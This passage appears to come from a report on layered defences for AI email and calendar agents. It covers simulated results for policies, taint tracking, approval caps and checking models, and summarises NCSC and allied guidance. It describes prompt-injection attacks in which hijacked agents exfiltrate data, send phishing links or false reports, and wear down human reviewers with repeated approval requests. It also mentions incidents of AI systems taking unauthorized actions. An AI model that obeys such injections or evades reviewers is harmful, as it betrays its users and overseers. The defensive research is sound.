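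Each action has an assigned severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, changing a machine's settings 9 and sending out confidential data 10. The simulated reviewer sees all severe actions, which are those that score 8 or more. With taint tracking, the reviewer also sees every action that scores 3 or more once the agent has read untrusted content.

The table shows some of the results. The persistent attacker has up to 25 tries and adapts to the defence. The hijacked model obeys every injection and tries every attack the researchers prepared.

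| Safeguards | Harmless tasks completed | Approval requests per harmless task | Persistent attacker succeeds | Hijacked model succeeds | Hijacked model takes a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 96% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 98% | 0 | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 98% | 0 | 31% | 62% | 8% |
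| Permissions for each task | 98% | 0 | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| The same, with approval | 97% | 0.31 | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| The same, with approval and taint tracking | 97% | 0.57 | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Approval and taint tracking, no policy | 99% | 0.60 | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The permissions for each task include a rule against sending out confidential data. Adding approval for severe actions did not improve security, because the policy had already blocked all the severe attacks. Approval helped only when taint tracking also sent the reviewer milder actions, such as a report with false contents or an email with a phishing link. The policy allowed these, but a person might notice something wrong.

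Much depends on how well the developer writes the policy. Of 33 ways to disguise a harmful call, simple checks on arguments let through 18, careful checks let through 6, and permissions set for each task let through 1. The other layers couldn't make up for missing rules. When each rule had a 60 percent chance of being in place, the hijacked model's average harm rose from 0.27 to 2.17 on the severity scale, even with approval and taint tracking.

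### Capping approval requests

Approval without a policy fails because a hijacked agent can keep asking. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches the first harmful request 74 percent of the time. After ten earlier ones, this falls to 36 percent. Persistence works even on a reviewer who never tires. If a reviewer always misses 10 percent of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 25 has a 93 percent chance of getting at least one through.

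A cap on requests limits this. After a set number of requests in one task, the software refuses all further ones without showing them to anyone. These are the simulated results for approval and taint tracking without a policy:

| Requests allowed per task | Hijacked model takes a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
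| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |

A cap of two barely reduces task completion here, but a severe action still occurs in more than a third of the cases. With task permissions also in place, a cap of one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered the task completion rate by about half a percentage point. Real tasks may need more approvals than these short ones. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose so that the software refuses the user's legitimate actions.

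### What the simulation cannot show

No people took part, and nobody ran the approval or taint-tracking layers with a real model. The formula for the reviewer is an assumption and probably generous, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands near the start of a session, far below 74 percent. A less careful reviewer would make approval look worse and strengthen the case for backing it with a policy.

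The near-zero results for task permissions partly result from the test's design, because the policy permits exactly the actions that the scoring program counts as authorized. Real developers have to work out what a request authorizes and will sometimes get it wrong. The severity scale also does not account for content, so a report that wrongly describes the pressure in a plant as normal scores only 3, like any other written file.

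Aljumaily and colleagues tested the policies on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks per model and defence. With the task permissions in place, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of cases, respectively, but only 1.3 and 7.7 percent of the attacks succeeded. All the successful attacks occurred in one task, which involved a false status report. This is good evidence that the policy works independently of the model.

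For the simulation, the researchers had also assumed that a detector becomes less effective under repeated attacks until it always fails. But in the same tests, spotlighting and a detector stopped every attack with the larger model. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests don't establish how much protection detectors add against adaptive attacks.

### One assistant with several layers

Suppose a developer builds the email and calendar assistant using these findings. Every request starts a new session with a temporary credential for that kind of task. The assistant can't browse the web or load images. It plans from the user's request, while a quarantined model reads the emails and calendar entries. Software labels the data and checks each call against a policy. A checking model and then the user review only the calls that the policy doesn't settle, and the user gets at most two approval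 requests per task.

For "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the credential allows the agent to read today's calendar and send email to John Doe. The attacker's calendar entry can't lead to a search for password resets, because neither the plan nor the credential allows one. The software sends the schedule without asking the user. The schedule can still include a false meeting or omit a real one.

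"Reply to everyone who asked to meet this week" is harder, because the emails determine the recipients. For each email, the quarantined model returns only a yes or no and a proposed time, and the software takes the address from the authenticated sender field. The planner fills in a standard reply. If the recipient isn't in the user's address book, the checking model compares the reply with the user's request, and the user then sees the real address and full text. An attacker who asks for a meeting may get a reply, but the standard wording keeps out anything from the mailbox. The replies are stiff, however, and the user has to handle an approval request for each stranger. With more than two strangers, the user has to split the job or raise the cap.

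The assistant can't pay an invoice because it has no credential for payments. It can put the details in a draft for the user, who should confirm the account number with the supplier through another channel.

| Layer | What it stops | What it lets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials and no web access | Use of other accounts, old emails and outside servers | Misuse of whatever the task requires | Few or no extra model calls, but some requests become impossible |
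| A model trained against injections | Most known attacks | New attacks and believable false facts | Fewer models to choose from |
| Planner and quarantined model | New tool calls and changed recipients | False or missing meetings | 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost in one test |
| Labels and policy | Private data going to people who may not see it | False text for permitted readers, and anything with a wrong label | Completed tasks fell from 84 to 61 percent in one test |
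| Checking model | Actions that don't fit the request | Harmful actions that look like a reasonable step | Two to three times as long per task |
| Approval | Recipients and actions the user recognizes as wrong | Whatever the user doesn't read or can't judge | About half a minute per request |

The overhead figures come from separate tests: Nikolić and colleagues tested the quarantined model, Costa and colleagues tested labels, He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested checking models, and Hossain and colleagues tested approval. Adding the figures up would overstate the total, because this assistant uses the last two layers only for some calls. The layers' failures also aren't independent. For example, a false meeting time passes every layer in the table.

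If the budget allows only some of these layers, credentials and the policy should come first. They protect against a fully hijacked model, and their checks add little delay. The checking model is the easiest layer to leave out of an assistant this narrow, though a coding agent with many possible actions may need a checking model more than a detailed policy.

### Official guidance

Government advice also prioritizes limits outside the model. The NCSC published interim guidance on agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions; formal guidance will follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency warns organizations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, network access that is off by default, a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. It also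 wants organizations to keep logs, name someone responsible and be able to stop an agent immediately. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that other organizations should be able to trace an agent's activity to its source.

The NCSC recommends first deciding how much autonomy the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels, in which the agent only makes suggestions, acts with a person approving each step, or acts alone. Agents with more autonomy need stronger controls.

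The United States takes a similar position. Its cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, with monitoring and human oversight. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also reports the agencies' concern that agents may act faster than people can review. Oversight therefore has to include limits set in advance and a way to stop the agent, as well as approval of individual actions.

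Two other bodies have mainly helped to define the problem. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks for language-model applications and has a separate list for agents. NIST, the US standards institute, includes prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. O'Reilly reports that NIST has called indirect injection the greatest security flaw of generative AI.

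The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, assigns continued work against prompt injection to the companies that develop models, and sandboxing, least privilege and monitoring to those that deploy agents. A small company that deploys an agent using someone else's model is therefore responsible for much of the practical work.

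The NCSC also leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept. A developer must choose which emails need approval, who counts as a trusted recipient and how many tasks to give up for a safer assistant. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C says that if the remaining risk is too high for a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model. The joint guidance similarly suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks. If the user wants the same schedule sent to John Doe every morning, a short script can copy the calendar into an email without a model reading it.
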